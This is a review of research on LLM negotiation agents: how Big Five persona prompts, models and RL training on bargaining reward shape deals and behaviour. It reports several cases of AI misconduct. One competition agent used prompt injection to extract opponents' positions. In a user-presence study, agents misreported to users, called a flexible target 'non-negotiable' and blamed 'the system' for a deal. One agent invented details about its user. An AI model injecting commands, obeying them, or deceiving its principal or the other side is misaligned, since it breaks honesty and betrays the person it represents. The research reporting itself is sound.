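The most common way to assign a personality is to list adjectives for one or more of the Big Five traits. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* makes an agent disagreeable by telling it that it is "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and four similar things. Words such as "very" and "a bit" set the strength of the trait.

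Other researchers convey a personality by describing behaviour. *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (Cohen, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample profile of an introvert who prefers to work alone, plans independently and may seem distant. The profile doesn't mention money, so the model has to infer how such a person would haggle.

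Labels such as "cunning" and "altruistic" usually come with an instruction, which can be much more direct than the label. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, the prompt for a cutthroat buyer includes instructions to push aggressively and spend as little as possible. Every buyer in the study already has the goal of spending little, so if this buyer pays less, the cause could be either its assigned personality or the repeated instruction to get a low price.

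### Who gets the better price?

*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (Noh and Chang, 2024), an early study of personality and payoffs, tested GPT-4 Turbo agents with ten personalities, each high or low on one Big Five trait. Pairs of agents divided $100 in 1,000 games, and apples, bananas and crepes in another 500. If they hadn't agreed after six rounds, both got nothing.

When dividing $100, disagreeable agents failed to reach a deal more often than most other agents but took a larger share when they succeeded. In completed deals with highly agreeable agents, they averaged $67 when they made the first offer and $59 when their partner did. When failed games were included, the more accommodating agents earned more.

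The result was different in the fruit games, where two players divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One player valued each apple at $1, each banana at $2 and each crepe at $3, and the other valued them at $3, $2 and $1. An even split gives each player $30, but both get $40 if each takes all of its favourite item and half the bananas. Agreeable agents were good at finding trades like this, and in completed deals they earned about as much as disagreeable ones. Agreement also rose from 64.3 per cent of games to 89.0 per cent. An agreeable personality therefore costs an agent most when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in haggling over a single price.

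Noh and Chang also scored the agents' messages for toxicity. Agents low in conscientiousness or high in neuroticism used the most toxic language. The disagreeable agents, which were the toughest bargainers, scored significantly lower, so tone and deal terms can vary separately. But every agent had an assigned personality, so we can't tell from the study how far each personality moved the model from its default character.

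The buy-and-sell game in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, from November 2025, does have a control without a personality. A seller with a product that cost 40 units of a fictional currency faces a buyer who will pay at most 60, and they have ten turns to agree. The seller "wins" if the price is above 50 and the buyer wins if it is below. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played 1,737 games with different pairs of personas:

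| Persona | Seller's wins | Seller's average price | Buyer's wins | Buyer's average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 55.96 | 63% | 46.38 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.08 | 62% | 47.04 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.57 | 55% | 49.04 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.50 | 61% | 46.74 |
| None | 33% | 47.54 | 48% | 50.99 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.88 | 42% | 52.39 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.63 | 44% | 52.33 |

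The personas clearly changed the terms of the deals. Competitive sellers got about 12 units more than altruistic ones, more than half of the 20-unit surplus. For buyers, the same two personas differed by 6 units. The paper's text gives win rates of around 63 per cent for competitive and cunning sellers, slightly lower than the rates in its table.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the persona. Averaged over all personas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 68 per cent of its games as a seller and Gemini 1.5 Flash won 5 per cent. Gemini's average price was 40.07, barely above cost. Since that average includes a few wins above 50, it must have made many of its other sales at a loss.

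The study counts both failed negotiations and deals at exactly 50 as draws, so it doesn't show how personas affect the deal rate. It also doesn't measure language, so we know that sellers assigned a cunning persona got higher prices, but not whether their messages sounded cunning.

High win rates also don't show that a persona persisted. A competitive seller might open at 80 because of its persona and then bargain like any other seller. The high opening could still raise the final price, so a seller whose persona lasted only one message could win most of its games. To show persistence, an experimenter would have to measure the seller's concessions turn by turn or change its incentive, such as by rewarding it for closing quickly.

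Cohen and colleagues found clearer effects of personality on language than on money. In their study, GPT-4o mini agents haggled over ten items from online classified adverts in Sotopia, a simulator of social encounters, producing 8,686 transcripts. Each agent had a target price, with a bonus for beating it and a penalty for missing it by a lot. Extraversion and agreeableness were associated with more positive language, and neuroticism with less. Extraversion had the largest effects on sentiment and on how hopeful or anxious the agents sounded.

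Personality also changed the scores for how believable the agents were, how well they achieved their goals and how much they learned, but it had no significant effect on the score for financial and material benefits. This is weak evidence that the terms stayed the same, because a score from −5 to 5 is a crude substitute for the price, and Cohen and colleagues report neither prices nor deal rates for these negotiations. Their behavioural descriptions may also have affected the terms less than "competitive" or "cunning" because they don't tell the agent how to bargain.

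### Why a bad temper hurts bargaining more than coding

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* uses the same personality adjectives in different tasks. In one task, teams of three agents wrote computer games together. In another, pairs haggled over consumer products. The agents in each team or pair had the same personality.

Low agreeableness changed how the coding teams talked much more than how well they worked. For GPT-4o, disagreements rose from almost none to 45 per cent of what the study classified as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgements. GPT-4o completed 9.5 project milestones on average, compared with 10.9 without a personality, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the four models, only Grok-3 did significantly worse. The paper's explanation is that code has to satisfy the same formal rules however rudely the programmers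 treat each other. That is reasonable, but with only five coding tasks, the study could have missed moderate losses.

In bargaining, the same personality all but eliminated agreement. Each figure below is the share of 100 negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | High agreeableness | No personality | Low agreeableness, neutral wording | Low agreeableness, harsh adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
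| GPT-4o | 71% | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 31% | 10% | 0% |

Another table in the paper gives Claude's rate without a personality as 40 per cent. These agents bargained through structured actions, such as making or accepting an offer, rather than free conversation, so insults probably didn't cause the failed deals. The personality seems to have directly affected the decision to accept, which is strong evidence that it can change more than tone. But the paper doesn't report prices, so we can't tell whether disagreeable agents would have got better terms in the deals they refused. Giving both sides the same difficult personality also makes deadlock more likely than pairing a difficult agent with an ordinary one.

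The neutral wording was a check on whether the harsh adjectives themselves had reduced agreement. It described the agents as direct, candid, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. Agreement still fell to less than half its usual rate, but it fell much further with the harsh adjectives. The paper concludes that negative words exaggerate the effect, perhaps because they trigger reactions that models learned in safety training.

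This is plausible, but the neutral version also removes "selfish" and "uncooperative", two unpleasant words that also describe how an agent should bargain. A blunt person who dislikes consensus may still accept a fair price, so the comparison changes the strength of the trait as well as the tone of the adjectives. A better comparison would use harsh and neutral descriptions that people had rated equally disagreeable.

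The paper also suggests that prompting for more agreeableness has little effect because developers already train models to be cooperative. Its bargaining results don't fit this explanation well. High agreeableness nearly doubled the rate of agreement for both GPT-4o and Claude, so both models can evidently bargain much more softly than they do by default.

### Agents and people in the same dispute

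Even when a persona changes the deal in the expected direction, the change may differ from what happens among people. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares agents with people in 248 role-played disputes. In the scenario, a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew says the seller sent the wrong one, and the two argue over a refund, negative reviews and apologies.

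Kwon and colleagues gave agents the same dispute and sampled their personalities from the distribution in the human data. They ran 500 simulations with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each party's score depended on the terms of the settlement and how much that party cared about each issue.

In all three models, more agreeable agents got lower scores. Among people, no personality trait predicted the score, but more neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and their partners were more likely to. None of the models reproduced that pattern.

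How agents argued depended heavily on the model. Kwon and colleagues measured how often a speaker answered a non-competitive message with a competitive one, such as a threat or an appeal to rules. People did so 23 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 42 per cent and Claude 11 per cent. These rates varied little with personality. A researcher who wants a quarrelsome buyer might therefore have more success changing the model than changing the adjectives that describe the buyer's personality.

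The contrast between agents and people is probably somewhat exaggerated. In the human data, more agreeable people cared more about apologies, so the researchers built that link into the agents' priorities. The score depends on those priorities, so the link may have contributed to the effect of agreeableness. Personality inventories also measure people's traits imprecisely, which makes weak relationships harder to detect, whereas an experimenter knows exactly which traits an agent received. The lack of a significant effect in 248 disputes doesn't prove that agreeableness never worsens people's outcomes.

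Still, the results are a good reason to check such agents against human data before using them as substitutes for people. Someone who used the agents to study mediation might conclude that agreeable people need protection from bad settlements, which these human disputes don't support. Making the agents follow their personas more closely wouldn't fix this, and could make it worse if agreeable agents then conceded even more.

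### Expressive in small talk, neutral in negotiation

Researchers disagree about how to interpret an agent's personality showing in one setting and fading in another. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* used the same personality prompts in four settings: small talk, a refund dispute, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. According to an LLM judge, high-trait and low-trait agents differed more in small talk and in the artwork task than in the dispute. The paper also cites earlier work in which an extraverted agent was humorous and expressive in small talk but more neutral and businesslike in negotiation.

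One can reasonably call this lost fidelity, because the prompt describes an extraverted agent and makes no exception for negotiations involving money. If extraverted and introverted agents sound the same in a negotiation, the persona has stopped affecting how they talk there, and the model may have returned to a businesslike default. A developer who promised a client a warm sales agent would have little use for one that loses its warmth when it starts negotiating.

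The case for normal adjustment comes from psychology. Whole Trait Theory, which *Personality Expression Across Contexts* adopts, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable average. An extravert is outgoing more often than an introvert, but can still be reserved during a tense dispute. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, cite a study of Reddit users in which 72 to 74 per cent of the variation in trait-related behaviour was within individuals, although some of that was measurement noise. By this standard, an agent that sounded equally cheerful everywhere would be unrealistic.

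*Personality Expression Across Contexts* favours adjustment as the explanation because the changes were systematic rather than random. That argument is too weak, because a model that always reverted to the same default in negotiations would also change systematically. The study has no human comparison yet, though one is planned. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for trait changes caused by context, says the field lacks systematic comparisons with human patterns. Kwon and colleagues provide human data, but for only one kind of situation.

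Some accounts also apply the idea of adjustment too broadly. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compares models' "personality switching" with the way people act differently in different social settings, but it includes switching that happens during long conversations. If the setting hasn't changed, drift is a more likely explanation than adjustment.

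The personality may not have faded in the dispute as much as the judge's scores suggest. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* also counted types of words. Highly agreeable agents scored 10.3 for positive emotion and disagreeable ones 4.6, in both the dispute and small talk. The agents' concessions, described earlier, also differed greatly. However, the sample may have been small, because every agreement rate in the paper is a multiple of 10 per cent, which would fit ten conversations per condition.

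Changing only the language of a negotiation provides a harder case for the adjustment view, because the item, the prices and the rules stay the same. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had pairs of Gemini 3.6 Flash agents haggle over 12 items in English and Korean, for 430 valid negotiations. They told cooperative buyers to concede readily and headstrong buyers to concede slowly, and gave neutral buyers no such instruction. The agents reached agreement at these rates:

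| Buyer's persona | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Giving a buyer a headstrong persona lowered the agreement rate by 13.9 percentage points in Korean but raised it by 9 points in English. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

In English, headstrong buyers closed more deals than neutral buyers, partly because neutral buyers often treated their target price as an absolute limit and walked away. Headstrong buyers were softer than neutral buyers only in English, but comparing headstrong buyers alone across the two languages would make them seem softer in Korean.

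Buyers made almost the same opening offers in both languages, but sellers later conceded much more in Korean. Korean-speaking sellers also softened confrontational moves, such as rejections and counter-offers, more often (11.7 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent in English). Tone and terms changed together, but the experiment doesn't show that politeness caused the concessions. The persona instructions were also in the language of the negotiation, and the Korean word for "headstrong" may be a stronger or weaker instruction than the English one. Repeating the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash again produced more agreement in Korean, but the overall difference was 13.9 points instead of 24.8.

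### How to tell adjustment from loss

Harry and Feng divide behaviour into parts that make the disagreement testable. In simplified form:

*behaviour = the persona's usual level + the situation's effect on everyone + the persona's own response to the situation + chance*

Suppose a warm agent scores 9 out of 10 for warmth in small talk and a cold agent scores 3. These invented scores show what could happen when they start to haggle:

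| Result in the negotiation | Warm agent | Cold agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adjust equally | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| The personas partly converge | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| The personas have no effect | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If both agents lose 2 points, bargaining has made them both cooler but left their personas intact. If both score 5, the personas no longer affect warmth. Scores of 6 and 4 are harder to interpret, because warm and cold people might also become more alike when they haggle. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's personalities and observe them in both situations. If the difference between warm and cold people also shrinks by about two thirds, the agents are adjusting much as people do.

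Experimenters would need to run each persona several times in each situation to separate its own response from chance. They would also need several people with each kind of personality, because an agent can match the average extravert without matching any particular one. Harry and Feng argue that an agent with a fixed profile can't reproduce how one person's response differs from that of others with the same profile. They say that any change such an agent shows between situations would fit anyone with that description. Their proof depends on two assumptions, and their own alternative, which gives an agent a different identity in each situation, hasn't solved the problem. They found almost no person-specific signal in any system they tested.

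They also found that agents with fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation, varying far less than real people do. This complicates the complaint that agents change too much, because an agent can be too rigid in general and still lose the one trait that a bargaining experiment is meant to test.

A simpler test, which needs no human data, is to return the agents to small talk after the negotiation. If the warm agent had only adjusted to the bargaining, its score should go back to about 9. If it stays near 5, the persona has probably drifted. A second group should make small talk throughout, to show how much warmth the agents lose just because the conversation is long.

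Neither test would show whether the reward was responsible, because a negotiation differs from small talk in subject and mood as well as in reward. Finding that out still requires comparing the same negotiation with and without the reward, as described earlier.

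## When agents bargain for people, do their instructions hold?

Companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Their personas are more practical than those of the altruistic sellers and nervous Mafia players in the simulations. Each agent represents a particular person or company, with things to buy or sell, price limits and sometimes a preferred bargaining style. If someone asks for a tough negotiator and the agent gives way at the first counter-offer, that person gets a worse deal.

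Results from experiments with agents that bargain for people seem to conflict on how much the agents' instructions matter. In two marketplaces that Anthropic ran, the choice of model affected the deals more than the instructions did. In a large competition at MIT and a study of people who wrote their agents' prompts, the results depended a lot on the prompt and its author. However, these experiments differed in what people could tell their agents and in what the researchers counted as a good result.

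### Asking for a tough negotiator

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents trade their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped the agent's system prompt. Each person had $100 to spend, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

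Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The other markets let Anthropic compare the effect of a better model with the effect of asking for an aggressive negotiator:

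| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | $0.95 higher, after adjusting for asking prices (not significant) |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | $0.56 higher (not significant) |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 points higher (not significant) | 5.2 points higher (not significant) |

The average price was about $20, so the model had a substantial effect on prices. Participants also closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku.

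The evidence about style is weaker than the evidence about models. Participants got Opus at random but chose their own style, and those who wanted an aggressive agent may also have owned different things. Claude used the interviews to identify which participants had asked for aggression, and any mistakes would tend to hide a real effect.

The adjustment for asking prices is also debatable. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more. Anthropic attributes almost all of this to the asking prices these sellers gave in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. If these sellers owned better things, the adjustment is right. But a high opening price is a standard way to bargain hard, and to the extent that sellers chose their prices for that reason, the adjustment removes part of the effect of aggressive bargaining.

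The comparison between models includes the effect of opening prices. When one participant put a lab-grown ruby up for sale, Opus asked for $60 and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and sold it for $35. A higher opening price therefore counts towards Opus's advantage if the model chose it, but not towards the effect of aggression if the participant chose it.

The estimates for style are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for aggressive buyers, calculated from the published p-value, runs from paying roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more. The experiment found no benefit from aggressive instructions, but it can't rule out one as large as the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, the better model.

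Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Once again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

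This is better evidence because Anthropic changed the instructions itself instead of relying on what people requested. Still, the result depends on which models and instructions it compared. If the two models had been similar in ability, the instructions would have accounted for more of the variation.

### A cowboy buys a bicycle

Agents can follow their instructions closely without getting better prices. Rowan, a participant in Project Deal, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent found a folding bicycle for $75 that needed some repairs. It offered $55, and the seller suggested splitting the difference at $65. The agent accepted in character, writing that it took off its hat and held it to its chest.

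The agent stayed in character from its advertisement to the end of the deal, but paid exactly the midpoint of the two opening figures. In another copy of the market, with Haiku selling, apparently the same bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38. The seller's model evidently affected the price, but the buyer's sad story had no obvious effect. This is one colourful example, and the agent gave up nothing by talking like a cowboy, so it doesn't show whether an agent would keep talking that way under reward pressure.

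Agents could also follow instructions about what to buy. Another employee, Mikaela, told her Claude agent to choose a present for itself for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls. The purchase was of little use to her, but the agent represented her correctly because it did what she had asked.

One Claude agent stayed friendly but stopped speaking as its user's representative and started speaking as a fictional version of the user. While arranging for the user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human on the internet instead of acting as an agent. The error differs from echoing, in which an agent takes the other side's role. In a more serious negotiation, an invented detail about the user's circumstances could mislead the other party or commit the user to something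 untrue.

### Prompts written to win

The participants in the MIT competition wrote whole strategies for their agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe how 278 people from more than 40 countries designed agents, tested them in a practice environment and revised them after a preliminary round. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The study, which PNAS published in 2026, covers 180,098 negotiations. All the agents used the same model, so differences between models couldn't affect the ranking.

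GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, which included friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, which included firmness and pressing one's own interests. Agents with warmer prompts asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language. Agents with more dominant prompts expressed less gratitude and had longer conversations.

The agents' traits were also associated with the terms of their deals. Warm agents earned more over all negotiations because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points than colder agents in the deals they completed. Dominant agents did better in completed deals but reached fewer of them. One would expect this pattern if the traits influenced the agents' decisions as well as their wording. But the researchers didn't assign warmth or dominance at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have given their agents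 better advice on other matters.

In an earlier version of the analysis, based on about 120,000 negotiations, the agent that claimed the most value was "Inject+Voss". It hid commands in its messages to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, a technique called prompt injection. When an opponent then made a worse offer than it had revealed it might make, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question that the negotiation author Chris Voss recommends. Opposing agents' ratings put Inject+Voss in the bottom 4 per cent for the impression it left, which lowered its overall standing because the competition counted impressions as well as value.

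The best all-round prompt told its agent to prepare before bargaining. The agent worked out its priorities, an acceptable price range, when to walk away and what the other side might want, and it kept this analysis hidden. The agent reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. The prompt probably succeeded more because of its detailed procedure than because of any temperament.

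Inject+Voss also shows how instructions can fail for reasons unrelated to reward. An opponent that revealed its position had followed a command from the other side, against the interests of the person it represented. It wasn't pursuing a better payoff, since the information weakened its bargaining position, and it hadn't slowly drifted out of character.

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied how much a deal reflects the person who wrote the agent's prompt. People wrote instructions for buyer and seller agents, and the researchers compared the results with negotiations between humans in the same setting. The agents' outcomes varied at least as much as the humans' did, according to Imas's abstract for a talk.

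The agents weren't told the gender or personality of the people who wrote their instructions, yet these characteristics helped predict the results. The differences must have reached the agents through the instructions. Some of the associations were the reverse of those in human negotiations, so an agent doesn't simply bargain as the person instructing it would. Imas, Lee and Misra also found that people differ greatly in "machine fluency", their ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue their aims.

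Even if the person who writes an agent's instructions has a large effect on its deals, that doesn't prove the agent is faithful. Suppose one bicycle seller tells an agent never to accept less than $50 and another forgets to mention a minimum. If the second seller's agent accepts $40, the two deals differ because different people wrote the instructions, but the agent has still failed to protect an interest it wasn't told about.

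### Why the results differ

How much a prompt appears to matter depends partly on what else varies in the experiment. If prompts, models and chance affect the price independently, then:

*share due to prompts = variance from prompts / (variance from prompts + variance from models + variance from chance)*

Variance is a measure of how widely the prices spread. Suppose that differences between short style requests contribute a variance of 1, differences between full strategies contribute 16, differences between models 9 and chance 4. With these invented figures, prompts would account for the following shares:

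| | Agents use several models | All agents use one model |
|---|---|---|
| Short style requests | 1/14, or 7% | 1/5, or 20% |
| Full strategies | 16/29, or 55% | 16/20, or 80% |

Project Deal's comparison of style and model is closest to the top left of this table, and the MIT competition is at the bottom right. Prompts could therefore look unimportant in one and decisive in the other even if the agents followed them equally well in both. For the same reason, a percentage from one study is weak evidence of how much prompts would matter in another.

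How specific the instructions are probably matters too. A full strategy can tell the model where to open, when to concede and when to leave, while a request to be tough leaves it to make those decisions. The simulations with assigned personalities are consistent with this, since large price effects appeared when a label such as "competitive" came with an instruction about how to bargain. Some participants in Project Deal asked for specific tactics, such as starting with very low offers, but Anthropic put everyone who wanted aggression into one group, so the group's average could hide the effect of a useful tactic that appeared in only a few prompts.

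Price limits reduce how much an agent's negotiating style can affect the price. If a seller asks for $14 and won't accept less than $10, the prices a tough agent and a soft one get can differ by only $4 unless buyers bid the price up. The median sale in Project Deal was $12, so many negotiations may have had little room for the price to move. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing the model still affected the price of the same items.

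Notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions* describe prompts with rich instructions as good and prompts that set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, as bad. That seems right as advice on getting a better deal, but the purpose of a limit is to protect the user from the worst outcomes. A limit is also the easiest instruction to check.

One setting in a prompt can matter more than everything else in it. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, a contract loses value with delay, and the researchers varied how patient the prompt told an agent to be. The patience setting accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variance in how the agents divided the surplus. That figure excludes variation the analysis couldn't explain, and it depends on how widely the researchers varied patience. But it is strong evidence that agents act on some instructions, especially those that directly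 affect their calculation of what to accept.

The patience in the prompt needn't match how much delay hurts the user. A company that loses money every week could still tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. The best patience setting varied by role and by model. Since patience describes how much an agent should mind waiting, this result comes closer than the others to showing the effect of a stated reward. However, it doesn't show a reward overriding a character, because the finding doesn't concern patience that conflicts with an assigned temperament.

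### What counts as representing someone well

Mark, a participant in Project Deal, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". If his agent accepted a low price for that reason, it followed his instructions, although the sale would seem like a poor result in a comparison of prices. To find out whether agents follow style requests, researchers would have to score the messages and concessions against each request. The published comparison of aggressive and other agents covers only sales and prices.

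Following a description also isn't enough if the description is incomplete. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. For Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each ranking with the one their agent produced. The two rankings put 61 per cent of pairs in the same order, where guessing would get about half right. That is good for a five-minute chat, but an agent could follow the preferences it inferred perfectly and still get the wrong book. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the participants, not because they traded badly.

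People may not notice when their agent does badly. Of the 28 Project Deal participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated individual deals as almost equally fair with either model. Asking people whether they are satisfied is therefore a poor substitute for checking what their agent did.

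*PieArena* (2026) makes some of this checking easier because its business-school negotiation cases have explicit constraints and exact payoffs. It includes 167 sessions between people and over 25,000 negotiations involving agents. When a case states what a client will not accept, a program can record a violation even if the deal earns a high score. A ranking based only on payoffs could place an agent that ignored its client's conditions above one that obeyed them.

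### When the user joins in

The agents in Project Deal couldn't consult their users once trading began. In practice, a user might answer questions, change a target or refuse a deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a user's presence changes an agent's bargaining, using seven games and eight models. If no user is present, the agent's prompt contains the user's preferences. Otherwise, the agent has to learn them in a private chat, can ask the user for advice during the negotiation and needs the user's consent to close the deal. GPT-5.6 Terra plays the user, and the opposing agent has no user.

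The researchers also tried users who took less part. A passive user sends only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and an opening-only user gives real guidance at the start and is passive afterwards. An LLM judge looked for misconduct, which included false reports, unsupported claims of urgency and claims to have done things the agent hadn't done:

| User | Payout compared with no user | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the other side |
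|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The higher payouts seem to have come from the user's guidance, since they disappeared when the user was passive. The increases were largest in games where one side's gain was the other's loss, such as haggling over a single price. Payouts did not rise significantly in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods and could benefit from finding good trades.

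Agents with active users also bargained harder by some measures. On average they opened more aggressively, and in six of the seven games they conceded in smaller steps. But they also made more offers, 5.0 per negotiation instead of 2.9, and spreading the same total concession over more offers makes each step smaller. For example, a seller who comes down from $80 to $62 concedes $9 per step in two steps and $4.50 per step in four.

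The finding most relevant to personas is that agents sometimes presented a user's flexible preference as an absolute limit. This happened in 2.92 per cent of negotiations without a user and 17.35 per cent of those with one. In one case, the user told the agent that a figure was a target, that a worse deal could still be acceptable, and that the agent shouldn't set a tougher limit of its own. The agent still told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

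That agent was tough and stayed on its user's side, but it disobeyed an explicit instruction and misled the other party. This behaviour correlated only very weakly with payouts (0.08). Some users might welcome a bluff that got them a better price, but the bluff could also end a negotiation that the user wanted to continue.

Pan and colleagues kept the payoffs the same with and without a user, so a change in reward can't explain the difference. The agents may still have exaggerated to get a better deal, since a tactic can be an attempt to earn more even when it doesn't work. A conversation with a user may also bring up more flexible targets than a written description does, which would give the agent more preferences to exaggerate.

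The misconduct was also unrelated to payouts, and some of it occurred even when the user contributed nothing. One agent told a passive user that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system" for closing the deal. Rates of misconduct towards users have no baseline, because an agent without a user has no user to mislead. Misconduct towards the other side can be compared with and without a user, and its rate roughly doubled with an active user. Longer negotiations explain about a third of that increase.

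The results here also depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured an active user in 50.0 per cent of negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 per cent. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the same family as the two models with the lowest rates, so its judgements may be biased in their favour, but this is unlikely to account for the gap of nearly 50 percentage points between Haiku and Terra.

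## What does training on bargaining reward do to a persona?

Nearly all the experiments described so far left the models' weights unchanged, whatever the prompt said about money. Several groups have instead trained models on the results of thousands of negotiations, and their agents usually got much better deals. None of these groups measured how well their agents kept to an assigned persona before and after training, so we have to infer the effect on personas from prices, deal rates and honesty ratings.

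### Play, score, update

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the agent plays the same negotiation several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the agent more likely to write whatever it wrote in the attempts that scored above average.

Suppose a bicycle buyer has a limit of $70 and a persona that describes it as friendly. These four attempts are invented:

| Tone of the attempt | Price | Gain | Compared with the average |
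|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | $66 | $4 | −$3 |
| Friendly | $64 | $6 | −$1 |
| Curt | $62 | $8 | +$1 |
| Curt | $60 | $10 | +$3 |

The score doesn't measure tone, but both curt attempts scored above average, so the update makes curt messages more likely. This happens even if curtness didn't cause the lower prices, because the update reinforces the whole attempt, including words that didn't help lower the price.

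If tone had no connection with price, the training updates wouldn't push the agent towards curtness in the long run, but they also wouldn't correct it if it became curt by chance. Any trait that the score leaves out can drift in this way. Training leaves the persona in the prompt but changes how much the agent's behaviour depends on it. For example, if friendly and stubborn buyers both earn most by opening at $10, training will teach both to open at $10.

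Many training methods add a general safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model:

*objective = average reward − β × distance from the original model*

The distance measures how much the two models' word choices differ. A large β preserves the original model's behavior, including its tendency to follow personas, but the model then learns to bargain more slowly.

### Negotiators who never learned to compromise

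The method predates today's language models. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls whose point values differed between players. They first trained a model to imitate human negotiators, then made two copies, keeping one fixed as a partner and updating the other to maximize its score.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, argue that this procedure produces a negotiator that can't compromise. About 80 per cent of the human dialogues ended in agreement, so the imitation model learned to agree to almost anything. In one example, it accepted two books worthless to it and scored 0 out of 10, while the agent trained against it scored 8. With such a partner, that agent had no reason to concede. People were less accommodating and often preferred to walk away with nothing.

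Chawla and colleagues tried changing the reward. They took a formula that economists use to describe how people feel about unequal outcomes, and one version of it, which they call fair, simplifies to:

*fair reward = own points − 0.75 × the gap between the two players' points*

A split of 8 points to 0 is worth 8 to a selfish agent but only 2 to a fair one, which would prefer 5 points each. They also tried changing the partner, by training some agents against one that was already selfish or fair. If a negotiation reached 20 messages, both sides got nothing. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six agents:

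| Reward | Partner in training | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The agents' own points did not differ significantly, but the selfish agents differed in how often people walked away. The one trained against another selfish agent lost about half as many deals as the others, probably because it had learned that refusing to concede earns nothing. An agent's character therefore depends on its training partner as well as its reward.

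The fair reward can also favor a deal that is worse for both sides. In one negotiation, the selfish agent that had trained with a selfish partner gave a person the only book, which was worth 10 points to that person, and kept items worth 7 points to itself. The fair formula scores that deal at 4.75, lower than it scores an even split of 5 points each. An agent with this reward will tend to avoid inequality even when it hurts nobody, which is not what most people mean by "fair".

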